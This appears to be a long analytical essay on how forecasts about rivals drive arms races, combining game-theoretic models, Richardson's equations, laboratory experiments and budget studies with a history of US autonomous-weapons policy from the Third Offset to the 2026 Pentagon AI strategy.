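In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) models states that are either greedy, meaning that they want war, or security seekers that would prefer peace. Each state chooses whether to arm, sees what the other has done and revises its opinion of it. Greedy states have more reason to arm, so a state that watches its rival arm is right to become more worried, even if the rival armed only out of fear. Kydd thus shows that build-ups can increase suspicion without the psychological bias that scholars had often blamed.

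Kydd disagrees with Baliga and Sjöström about whether a tiny chance of meeting an aggressive rival can start a race. In Kydd's model it can't, because security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. The model has only two kinds of state, so there are no nearly aggressive states through which fear could spread. Real governments surely vary by degrees, which favours Baliga and Sjöström's approach, but the squared example shows that such variation doesn't always cause a race.

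In Kydd's model, peaceful states can also show their intentions by not arming, which is more convincing than words. *Causes of War* restates the idea with states that must mobilise before they can attack, so a state that stays unmobilised proves that it will not strike first. If aggressive states are rare enough, the most peaceful states risk staying unmobilised, and one such state is enough to keep the peace with another security seeker. This works only if the rival can see the restraint. An empty missile silo can provide that proof, but a promise to keep a human in charge of each drone attack is much weaker evidence.

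### Laboratory tests

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) tested the 2004 model directly. Each of 160 participants played one stag hunt for money against an anonymous opponent. Khan gave them different costs of building, which their opponents could not see, and divided them into four groups of 40. The multiplier condition held in two groups and failed in the other two. In one group of each kind, the players could exchange free-form messages before choosing.

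The theory predicts that everyone will build when the multiplier condition holds and players cannot exchange messages. Among the groups without messages, Khan found no significant difference in building between those where the condition held and those where it did not. With only 20 pairs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the theory predicts a very large one. The participants may not have followed the chain of reasoning far enough. Messages did reduce building, as the theory predicts. (Khan reports this reduction in the thesis's abstract and chapter summary but writes the opposite in one sentence of the introduction.) Khan also tested the provocation model. In some versions, more players chose the aggressive option after a third party recommended it, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

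*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) provides stronger evidence that fear leads people to arm. The researchers paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a "rocket", which the instructions called a token. A player with more rockets than the opponent could pay AU$1.50 to strike, which wiped out the victim's lottery earnings so far and 90 percent of any later ones. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both.

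Striking costs money and earns nothing. Players who cared only about money, and knew that their opponents did too, would therefore never strike or buy a rocket, but the students did both.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Players cannot see them | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
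| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

Players in the first two versions spent about 60 percent of the AU$12 maximum on weapons that had no productive use. Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer but did not reduce average spending, which fits the point that a race does not depend on seeing the rival's weapons. The comparison is not clean, because early strikes cut short many races in the visible version. Among pairs that stayed at peace, players who could see each other's rockets spent more than players who could not (AU$10.38 against AU$7.96).

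In 17 pairs in the visible version, one player gained a lead. Nine of these leaders struck at once and four struck later. Someone who expects an opponent to catch up has a reason to strike early, so fear seems to explain many of these strikes. Spite may explain some of them, since three players struck in the last round, when they had no future earnings left to protect. In an earlier experiment, Abbink and de Haan let players strike without buying weapons first and found that fear could lead up to 80 percent of them to strike.

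Neither experiment closely resembles a defence ministry. Students who take home about AU$30 after an hour have no intelligence agencies, allies or generals to consult. But the Monash experiment does show that people will pay for weapons against an opponent who has nothing material to gain by attacking. Given Khan's result, we can't assume that they do so because of the reasoning in the 2004 model.

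### When states can wait, hedge or back down

Real states decide about weapons repeatedly and can respond to what a rival did last year. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, repeats Baliga and Sjöström's game indefinitely. In the repeated game, a state that builds first risks setting off a permanent race with a rival that had no plans to build. The fear of starting such a race counteracts the fear of the rival's weapons. In Balsgaard's equilibrium, states in a stag hunt never build first, and even some dominant types hold back. This equilibrium requires governments to value the next period more than half as much as the present one.

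Repeating the game can greatly reduce the share of states that build. Balsgaard assumes that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With m = 0.2 and d = 0.8, half of all states build in the one-shot game. If governments value the next period at 90 percent of the present one, only about 6 percent build at the start of the repeated game.

Repetition also reverses the effect of pacifist states, which would not build under any circumstances. Lowering d to 0.6 doubles their share from 20 to 40 percent. In the one-shot game, this cuts building from 50 to 33 percent, because states have less to fear. In the repeated game, it raises building from about 6 to 11 percent, because an aggressive state that builds is more likely to go unpunished. Balsgaard uses the model to explain why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons after 1945. The model works less well for autonomous weapons, because states can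 punish a rival for building only if they can see that it has built, and that is harder to see with autonomous weapons.

A choice between building and not building also leaves out hedging, in which a state pays for research and the ability to produce a weapon quickly without fielding it. A state that could catch up within months would lose less from being caught without the weapon. Suppose hedging halves that loss, d, from 12 to 6. For the state with a cost of 4, the tipping belief rises from 30 percent to 64 percent. In the evenly spread example, the share of states that build falls from 100 percent to 11 percent, leaving aside the cost of the hedge itself. But if the rival mistakes the research for a full programme, hedging could itself start a race. Estimating how large a build-up becomes would also require a model of spending over time rather than a yes-or-no choice.

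The model also treats each state as a single person. *The Hobbesian Trap* describes a leader who loses office only if the rival acts aggressively and the leader has not. A leader caught without the weapon therefore loses the value of office on top of the country's loss. If staying in power is worth 8 to a leader whose country has c = 4, m = 0.5 and d = 12, the tipping belief drops from 30 percent to 18 percent. At a belief of 20 percent, the leader would build the weapon even though the country would be better off waiting.

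Fear spreads only if d is larger than m. When the gain from having the weapon alone is larger than the loss from going without it, some states are in a game of chicken, where each side wants to arm only if the other will not. With c = 4, m = 6 and d = 2, a state builds only if it thinks the chance of a rival programme is below 50 percent. If it believes a forecast that the rival will build, it gives up, as in Merton's suicidal prophecy. In this game, hawkish provocateurs lose their influence and pacifists gain some, because pacifists can persuade their own side to back down.

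Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model two states that claim the same territory. They find that fear makes states more aggressive when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, provided that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. When conflict would be very destructive, the contest is more like chicken. The model covers seizing land, not buying weapons, so it is only a rough guide to arms races. For cheap drones, the stag hunt seems more plausible, because few governments would treat an enemy's drones as a reason to do without their own.

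## What happens to spending when each side overestimates the other

Games with a yes-or-no choice can't show how much a mistaken estimate adds to a budget, so researchers usually start with a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who began modeling the causes of war during the First World War. In his equations, each side adds arms in response to the other's, so overestimating the rival raises spending at home, which then raises the rival's spending. The size of the effect depends on how strongly states react to each other, and decades of statistical work have found little evidence that they react in any consistent way.

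### Richardson's equations

Let x be the arms of one country and y the arms of its rival. In the notation of Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. The reaction coefficient k is how strongly the country responds to its rival's arms. The fatigue coefficient a is how much the burden of its own arms slows its arming. The grievance g is a fixed push towards arming that would remain even if the rival had no weapons. For the second country, l, b and h play the same roles.

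An extra unit of arms in the first country eventually leads the second to add l/b units, and the first responds to those by adding kl/ab units. If kl/ab is below one, each echo is smaller than the last and both countries settle at a fixed level. So the race is stable if

ab > kl,

or, in words, if the two fatigue coefficients multiplied together exceed the two reaction coefficients multiplied together. If they don't, and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit. Richardson thought that such growth could lead to war. Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

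Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, criticizes them for the same reason, since the states react automatically and never decide anything. This is a weakness in a theory of why governments arm, but it also makes the effect of a wrong estimate easy to trace.

### Adding a mistaken estimate

In Richardson's model, each country knows exactly what its rival has. Suppose instead that each responds to its own estimate of what the other has, and that both countries have k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10. Each would settle at 10 without a rival, and at 20 with a rival and accurate estimates.

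| Error | First side settles at | Second side settles at | First side believes the second has |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First side overestimates by 50% | 28 | 24 | 36 |
| Both overestimate by 50% | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Both overestimate by 100% | Never settles | Never settles | Twice the true figure |

Suppose only the first side is wrong. The rival has 20, but the first side believes it has 30 and builds up to 25. The rival, which estimates correctly, responds by building up to 22.5. The first side now believes the rival has almost 34, so it builds up to about 27, and the two finally stop at 28 and 24. The error has led the rival to build up by 20 percent, and analysts who had warned of a build-up could point to that growth as confirmation. But the rival never gets near the 36 that the first side believes it has, so the forecast is self-reinforcing without being self-fulfilling.

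The same holds if officials commit to a fixed forecast. If they predict that the rival will have 30, they build up to 25 and the rival goes to 22.5, a quarter of the way from 20 to 30. That quarter is kl/ab, the size of the echo. The echo is less than one in any stable version of the model, so a rival that sees the situation accurately will move only part of the way towards the other government's mistaken forecast.

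If the rival is making the same mistake, the errors compound. When both sides overestimate by 50 percent, each settles at 40. If the first side had estimated accurately, the rival would have stopped at 28. An initial forecast that the rival would reach at least 30 therefore comes true only because the first side acted on its own exaggerated estimate, which passes the strict test for a self-fulfilling forecast. Neither government learns that it was wrong, since each has 40 and believes the other has 60.

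If each side overestimates the other by 100 percent, it reacts as if k were 1, which exactly cancels its fatigue. Only the grievance is left, and it adds 10 units in every period. Larger overestimates make the growth exponential. If both sides underestimate by 50 percent, they settle at about 13. Errors in the two directions don't cancel out, because a 50 percent overestimate adds 20 to each side's arms while a 50 percent underestimate removes only about 7.

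These results depend on k. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, each side's spending would settle at 11.1 with accurate estimates and at 11.8 if both overestimated by 50 percent, an increase of only 6 percent. The number of rivals also matters. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. In the example, if three countries each reacted to both others with k = 0.5, their spending would never settle, even with accurate estimates.

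### Do military budgets react to each other?

Richardson tested the model on the two European alliances' spending between 1908 and 1914, and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. But other processes produce the same curve. Smith explains that each country's own arms industry might push its budget up every year, or both countries might be responding to a third. In the equations, k and l could be zero while g and h rose, as they would if both countries were buying drones only because of the war in Ukraine. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found a real case of this ambiguity. The two countries' military budgets were linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model requires.

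A better test is whether a rise in one country's spending predicts a rise in the other's, after allowing for each country's own past spending. This still takes a lot of judgement, because the researcher has to choose between dollars, shares of national income and numbers of warheads, pick an exchange rate, and decide how many years a reaction may take. Smith warns that researchers can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

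*The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) is the main survey of this work. Smith says it found limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. Dunne and Smith also argue that theory gives no reason to expect a constant k, and that one can't study two countries in isolation from the wider strategic situation.

Tests on the Cold War superpowers, the seemingly obvious example, gave little support to the idea that rivals drive up each other's spending. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) compared American and Soviet spending on offensive nuclear forces from 1952 to 1976, allowing for delays of one to five years in each side's reaction. They found no positive reaction on either side and called the nuclear arms race "a chimera". When Soviet spending rose, American spending if anything fell. Each country's own spending in the previous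 year accounted for most of the pattern.

I think that goes further than the data allow. Last year's budget nearly always predicts this year's, but it already reflects the country's earlier responses to its rival. The Soviet Union may also have reacted slowly. Offensive nuclear forces took 17.7 percent of American defence spending in the late 1950s and 5.9 percent in the late 1960s. The Soviet share rose from 2.9 percent in the early 1950s to 13.2 percent in the early 1960s and stayed at about that level. Kugler and colleagues treat these opposite movements as evidence against a race. But the figures would look much the same if the Soviet Union had taken a decade to catch up with an arsenal the Americans had built earlier, and a five-year limit could miss that reaction.

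Other researchers got different answers for the same rivalry. According to Kugler and colleagues, John Lambert found that the reaction was strongest over two years, while Charles Ostrom found that neither an arms-race model nor a model of budgets growing by habit did better than a random model.

Smith reports more evidence of a stable action-reaction process in Indian and Pakistani military spending from 1962 to 1997, though it seemed to break down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Other studies differ even on the earlier decades. *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* (Sheikh and Aslam, 2015) reviews a 1990 study in which Pakistan responded to Indian spending but India did not respond to Pakistan's. In a 1994 study, Ido Oren found that each country spent more when the other behaved more aggressively, but less when the other's spending rose.

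Sheikh and Aslam's estimates for 1972 to 2010 show each country's military spending rising in response to the other's, and *Rivalry Dynamics* also finds a positive effect with data up to 2020. But in Sheikh and Aslam's figures, Pakistan's average spending after inflation fell by 13 percent between the 1990s and the 2000s while India's rose by 52 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a steady mutual reaction. *Revisiting Arms Race between India and Pakistan* (Amir-ud-Din, Sajjad and Aziz, 2020) concludes that Indian spending affects Pakistani spending but not the reverse. *Understanding the Arms "Race" in South Asia* (Dalton and Tandler, 2012) argues that there is no race, because the two countries are pursuing very different goals.

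This pair probably fits better than the superpowers because Pakistan plans mainly against one neighbour, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had allies and commitments worldwide. The data are also better. Soviet spending was secret, so Western analysts estimated what Soviet weapons would have cost to make in the United States. A weak result for the superpowers may partly reflect errors in those estimates.

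The distorted estimates are still useful for studying the effect of forecasts because, as Kugler and colleagues point out, American officials planned with them too. Their test for the United States came fairly close to measuring how spending responded to what officials believed, and it found no increase. This is some evidence against the idea that exaggerated estimates drove total American spending on these weapons. It isn't conclusive, since analysts may have revised the estimates after the decisions, and yearly totals can hide a strong reaction within a single programme.

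Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. The combined spending of a country's rivals had a small and statistically insignificant effect on its own spending. They also tested the effect of spending in a country's "security web", meaning all the countries that could affect its security, whether hostile or not. This effect was clearly positive when they left out most members of the Cold War alliances. One explanation they offer is that countries want to keep up with their neighbours' latest equipment even when they don't feel threatened. Drones could spread this way even if no country expected an attack.

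### A simulated race in autonomous systems

Without an estimate of k for autonomous weapons, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) simulated a race in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*. They work at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and published the study through NATO's science and technology organisation. They used system dynamics, which models how quantities such as budgets and stocks of weapons change through feedback loops with delays. They started from a 1984 model that applied Richardson's equations to the Cold War and added budgets, procurement and technology.

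The simulation has two imaginary countries. The "hegemon" starts with a larger economy, better systems and faster procurement. The "rising nation" is poorer but grows faster, and it needs fewer people to operate its autonomous systems because it accepts less human control. Each country estimates the other's stock of autonomous systems, with a built-in error of around 25 percent in either direction, and decides how large a lead it wants. Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times over 30 simulated years with different combinations of assumptions.

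A run counted as an arms race if either country's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent in five years, or about 8.4 percent a year. About 40 percent of the runs met this test, which doesn't match the "most" in the abstract. In roughly a fifth of those, only one country's spending grew that fast. If both must grow that fast, the share drops to about 32 percent of all runs.

Races were more common when both countries reacted quickly. Larger errors about the rival's stock also increased the urgency to build, as in the worked example. But the published comparisons vary the countries' policies, not the size of the error, so they don't show how many races would have been avoided if each side had known the other's actual stock.

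The winner of each run was the country whose fleet had the higher total effectiveness at the end, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness.

| Policy | Runs with a race | Hegemon wins if there is a race | Hegemon wins if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| Hegemon obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% |
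| Each obstructs the other | 0% | No races | 97% |

The cap allows a system to carry out its own suggestions only after a person approves them. It made races less frequent but moved the competition from quality to quantity, where the rising nation did better. Obstruction means cutting off the rival's funding, skilled staff or components, for example by banning exports or luring scientists away. It looks extremely effective in the table, but the model leaves out its costs and any diplomatic fallout. In Richardson's terms, a country whose rival was cutting off its supply of scientists and microchips would surely have a larger grievance, which would push up its spending.

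Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a hegemon might need to reconsider its ethical standards if they put it at a serious disadvantage. This depends heavily on their choice to represent those standards as extra operators and longer training, because a country that pays more for each system will tend to end up with fewer of them. The model also leaves out alliances, negotiation and war, and the experts who advised on it all worked in or around Dutch defence. The 40 percent figure is the share of the chosen combinations of assumptions that produced a race, not the probability of a real one, and Wilmes and van Waas consider some of those combinations unrealistic.

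### Why no one can yet test autonomous weapons

The statistical tests need a long run of comparable figures from both sides. Kugler and colleagues had 25 years of data and still worried that the series was too short. The American series for autonomy has barely begun, and it has no Chinese or Russian counterpart.

Spending would be a poor measure of the race because it barely reflects improvements in software. Dunne and Smith observed that researchers have mostly studied races in quantity between similar opponents because those are the easiest to estimate, and that races in quality may matter more. Researchers studying autonomous weapons would also have to separate how at least three major powers are reacting to each other from what all of them are learning from the war in Ukraine.

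A researcher testing the effect of forecasts would also need to know what each government believed about the other each year, and those estimates are mostly secret. Even if China began publishing a matching series now, the two countries wouldn't have 25 years of figures until the 2050s.

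## How forecasts about rivals became American weapons programmes

Statistical studies haven't settled whether military budgets respond to beliefs about rivals, but individual decisions can also be studied through speeches, committee reports and participants' recollections. Five decisions between 2014 and January 2026 shaped American policy on military autonomy, and officials defended most of them by pointing to China or Russia. They worried mainly about China's growing stock of missiles and ships, and chose autonomy as the answer to it. They less often predicted that either country would soon have autonomous weapons.

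### The Third Offset

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset in the autumn of 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, led it until 2017. An offset strategy makes up for a rival's strengths with better technology instead of matching them weapon for weapon. The United States had used nuclear weapons this way against larger Soviet forces in the 1950s, and stealth and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) describes the new version as an attempt to do the same to China and Russia with AI, machine learning and unmanned systems.

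The forecast behind it was mainly about missiles. In a December 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) warned that two large states were spending heavily to match American guided weapons and would soon be able to keep American forces out of a region, or hit them hard once they arrived. He proposed five technologies in response: learning machines, computers that help commanders decide, equipment that assists soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and, last, autonomous weapons. Even under that last heading, he described "semi-autonomous" weapons.

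Work also made a separate forecast about autonomy, on thinner evidence. He said that China was investing heavily in robotics, and he quoted General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, who had predicted that a fully robotic unit might soon be able to fight independently. A slide presentation by Scharre, in *Ground Robotics*, includes more of the passage, in which Gerasimov went on to ask how Russia should fight "a robotized enemy" and what robots it would need itself. Gerasimov was thus also making a forecast about rivals, and Work cited it as a sign of what Russia was preparing.

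Work also hypothesised that authoritarian governments will be drawn to fully automated weapons because they distrust their own people. His evidence was that Soviet planners had wanted to automate their system for finding and striking targets. This reasoning is the opposite of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and plans the way one's own side does. But it can lead to an equally alarming forecast that the rival will build the weapon one's own side has decided to avoid.

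In May 2016 Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators", a reference to the killer robots in the films, and the machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". That August Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon, said that others would build such weapons with fewer constraints and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. In stag hunt terms, Work was asking about the loss from being caught without the weapon. Kendall also treated the rival's decision to build as nearly certain, so a government that agreed with him would build the weapon too.

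Work did not draw that conclusion. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said at an event that the Daily Herald covered, though he allowed exceptions. In his 2015 speech, he had given the example of air defences, which may not have time to wait for a person. The forecast about Terminators therefore supported research and preparation but left open whether the United States would build such weapons itself.

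These gloomy forecasts came partly from the way the Pentagon planned. Work explained that a defence programme should focus on what potential adversaries can do, not necessarily on what they intend. This is a sensible precaution when intentions are secret and can change within a year. It also means planners prepare for anything a rival could build, almost as if the probability that the rival will build it were 100 percent. Under that rule, the estimate always exceeds the tipping belief, however peaceful the rival may be.

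The Third Offset mostly produced knowledge. Work told his audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for war games, experiments and demonstrations, but no big new ship. In the terms used earlier, this was largely hedging. Gentile and colleagues report that the best-known product of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which worked on quick fixes, was an air-defence missile adapted to sink ships. They think it would be difficult to call the Third Offset a success if it meant using AI and autonomous vehicles to change the military balance, but they credit it with changing how the Pentagon thought. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states, rather than terrorism, as the main American concern, and participants in the Third Offset saw their own ideas in it.

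Critics applied Merton's phrase within weeks of Work's speech. *The self fulfilling prophecy of high tech war* (2015), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argued that American fear of losing the technological lead would help cause that loss. The knowledge behind AI is easy to obtain and companies do much of the work, so whatever the Pentagon developed would benefit every side. By this argument, rivals catch up by copying, whether or not American spending frightens them. Work largely accepted the premise, expecting "a lot of fast followers" and no lasting advantage, but he thought the answer was to keep moving faster than the followers.

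### The Commission's case for being ready

Work carried the argument into his next role, as vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress set up the Commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners wrote in their interim report that the United States had to examine concepts for autonomous operations "in light of the choices being made by our strategic competitors". Breaking Defense (2019) noted that the report never used the phrase "human in the loop".

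The Commission's 756-page final report came out in March 2021. In a passage that Army Times quoted, the Commission predicted that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act. A forecast in this form is hard to prove wrong, because if the government acts and keeps its lead, the commissioners can say that the warning worked. It is a suicidal prophecy by design, meant to prompt the action that would prevent it from coming true. At the public meeting on the report, Work predicted that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" between great powers, according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*.

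The forecast justified two kinds of recommendation, the first of which was for money and reorganisation. The Commission asked for $40 billion of federal investment in AI, which it called "a modest down payment" (ITPro, *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*), and for a Pentagon that would be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this goal as service members having basic digital skills and the software and infrastructure to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The Pentagon was to set performance goals and design a shared network for all the services by the end of 2021. These plans were for military AI in general, and the Pentagon could have carried out nearly all of them without building a weapon that picks its own targets.

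The other recommendation was to reject a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives three reasons:

- **Definition.** Governments had discussed the weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing what they were. A treaty might be too vague, or might restrict weapons that American forces already had.
- **Verification.** Inspectors would need to see the code inside a weapon at short notice, and no government was likely to allow that.
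- **Unequal effects.** Russia and China would probably sign without complying, so a ban would restrain mainly the countries that obey international law. It could also divide the United States from any allies that joined.

Only the last of these depends on a forecast about rivals. The problems of definition and verification would remain even if Russia and China were entirely sincere, although they would matter less. To support its distrust, the Commission pointed out that neither country had published anything like the American directive on autonomous weapons. It conceded that their procedures were secret, "if they exist at all", so the forecast rested partly on a lack of information. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the Commission's confidence that well-tested weapons could obey the laws of war with the doubts of human rights and arms control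 groups.

The commissioners also accepted part of the critics' argument. They warned that competition could push states to field "new and untested systems" and leave people less time to oversee attacks. On nuclear weapons, they urged the United States, Russia and China each to promise that only humans would authorise a launch. They called this problem "a classic prisoner's dilemma" but reasoned that states would have less incentive to automate if they were confident that others were not doing so. That reasoning describes a stag hunt, since in a true prisoner's dilemma a state would do best to automate whatever it expected others to do. NSCAI did not extend its reasoning about nuclear launches to autonomous weapons in general, where it judged that promises from Russia and China would be empty.

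The Pentagon was still some way from its goal when the 2025 deadline passed. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, showing that 80,000 of its roughly 3.5 million personnel, or about 2 percent, were using commercial AI tools in December 2025. This is a rough measure, because the Pentagon also had its own AI systems and people can be ready to use a tool without using it. Still, the Commission had asked for AI to be everywhere. It had also wanted leadership from the top, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved its main AI office down into its research arm. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warned that the move would signal to the armed forces that AI was not yet ready for serious use.

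### Replicator and its successor

Kathleen Hicks, President Biden's deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She argued that China's biggest military advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to respond with thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They were to be "attritable", or cheap enough to lose, and Breaking Defense notes that they were meant particularly for the Pacific.

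Hicks's argument started from the ships and missiles China already had. She forecast that American forces might be outnumbered in a future war and that ordinary shipbuilding could not close the gap in time. Her argument did not depend on China having autonomous weapons. Replicator therefore differs from the case Kendall described, in which the United States builds autonomous weapons because others will. The decision was also less sensitive to news about Chinese AI, since China would still have had its ships and missiles even if it had abandoned autonomous drones.

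By the August 2025 deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands, according to press reports at the time. A programme that falls short can still affect a rival. Hicks had publicly announced the number and the date, so a Chinese planner who believed them would have prepared for a much larger force than the one that arrived.

Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), dates from the same year. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called it "a pathfinder". Its staff worked directly with companies, testing drones and "orchestration tools" (programs that coordinate many machines at once) and telling the makers what needed fixing. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney added that the group would buy small batches and keep improving them, rather than settle on one design and buy it for years.

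This purpose comes more from the speed of technical change than from any estimate of a rival. Hurst cited flexible timing, a one-time increase and fast-changing technology as reasons for putting most of the group's huge 2027 request in a separate bill. He was explaining the method of funding, so it means little that he didn't mention China. But officials presenting the same budget had also cited the drone war in Ukraine. By then the case for buying drones no longer depended on Hicks's comparison with China, even though the group had inherited her programme.

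### "Speed wins"

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that made speed a goal in itself. Hegseth ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of military systems, arguing that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as adding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

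A military could have good reasons to give up some reliability for speed. An air-defence system that sometimes errs may still save more lives than one that arrives after the war. But the balance depends on how close the rival is and on the type of system, since a mistake in a document summary does much less harm than a mistake in choosing a target. Hegseth's sentence includes neither condition. A government that followed it literally would behave like a dominant type and hurry regardless of what China did.

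This decision comes nearest to the danger Scharre described in 2019, in which each military cuts testing because it thinks others are doing so. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue more broadly that the race metaphor may be a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires, since each country's faster investment looks aggressive to the other. They also argue that moving faster doesn't secure a lead, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. Just learning that the approach worked helped competitors choose a direction, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later.

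That example comes from commercial language models, which anyone can try. A drone's targeting software is harder to examine unless the drone is for sale or has been captured, so military leads might last longer. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that a lead in stealth aircraft has lasted for decades, which they attribute to manufacturing skills that are difficult to copy.

The most visible result so far is in office work. Michael said that 1.5 million Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools by June 2026, up from 80,000 six months earlier. Fortune added that no one yet knew whether the resulting work was any good. Any effects of haste on autonomous weapons should show up in the pending revision of the Pentagon's directive, which prompted Senator Gallego's letter about testing.

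### Does news about rivals change minds?

Survey experiments can isolate one part of how forecasts lead to investment. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the wording.

Survey work on autonomous weapons began in 2013, when the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested a claim by Human Rights Watch that the idea of killer robots revolted the public. A majority of Americans opposed the weapons, including a majority of military personnel, and people who were unsure leaned towards caution (Carpenter 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*). *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz 2016) repeated a version of Carpenter's question with added information about the circumstances, and found that Americans supported developing the weapons more when they learned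 that others were developing them. In a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*), Horowitz said that people's moral qualms go away "all of a sudden" when they are told that adversaries already have the technology under way.

In the models' terms, people who change their answer in this way are playing a stag hunt. Those who support the weapon in both versions resemble dominant types, and those who oppose it in both resemble pacifists. Horowitz's result therefore suggests that some members of the public base their support on forecasts, as a spiral of fear requires.

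Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about what such answers mean. Campaigners had appealed to the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war, and Carpenter objected to using this experiment to measure it. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, called Carpenter's survey the starting point for his own study and defended adding context to the question. Their dispute matters less here, because a politician who wants people's support has learned which argument to use, whether or not their consciences have changed.

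Later experiments have looked at other reasons for opposition. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, argue that attitudes to an unfamiliar weapon may reflect doubts about its effectiveness as much as moral objections. *Algorithmic Aversion?* varied three concerns: accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. If doubts about effectiveness are important, news of a rival's programme could raise support both by making people more afraid and by suggesting that a competent military has judged the weapon worth having.

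The choice of enemy may also affect public support for autonomous weapons. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* explains that they did so because earlier studies relied almost entirely on Americans and often used terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. Including Chinese respondents is especially useful here because a race needs both publics, or at least both governments, to react.

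All of these experiments measure the opinions of voters, who don't write defence budgets. Defence officials may respond differently because they have secret intelligence, careers to protect and budgets that are already committed. A closer test would randomly give officials different estimates of a rival's programme and ask each of them to divide a fixed sum among weapons. A second version could keep the facts the same and change only the phrase, for example from "AI race" to "AI competition". That would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of information about the rival's programme.

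### Who gains from the forecast at home

The main alternative explanation is that American institutions wanted these weapons anyway and found the forecast useful. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, thought that the armed services' own aims were the largest motive. Naval analysts believed that the Navy might be able to buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one modern destroyer. A swarm of them would be harder to target, and losing a dozen would matter less than losing a destroyer. The Army wanted robots to replace soldiers in the most exposed positions. Klare wrote that planners were also watching their competitors' robotic ambitions and were determined to prevail.

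These motives are difficult to separate, because some of them depend on forecasts about rivals. The Navy's worry that large ships are vulnerable makes sense if a future enemy has many accurate missiles, which is itself a forecast about China or Russia. Saving money and protecting soldiers depend less on such forecasts. An army would want to send a robot through a doorway first whether the enemy behind it was Chinese, Russian or a militia with rifles.

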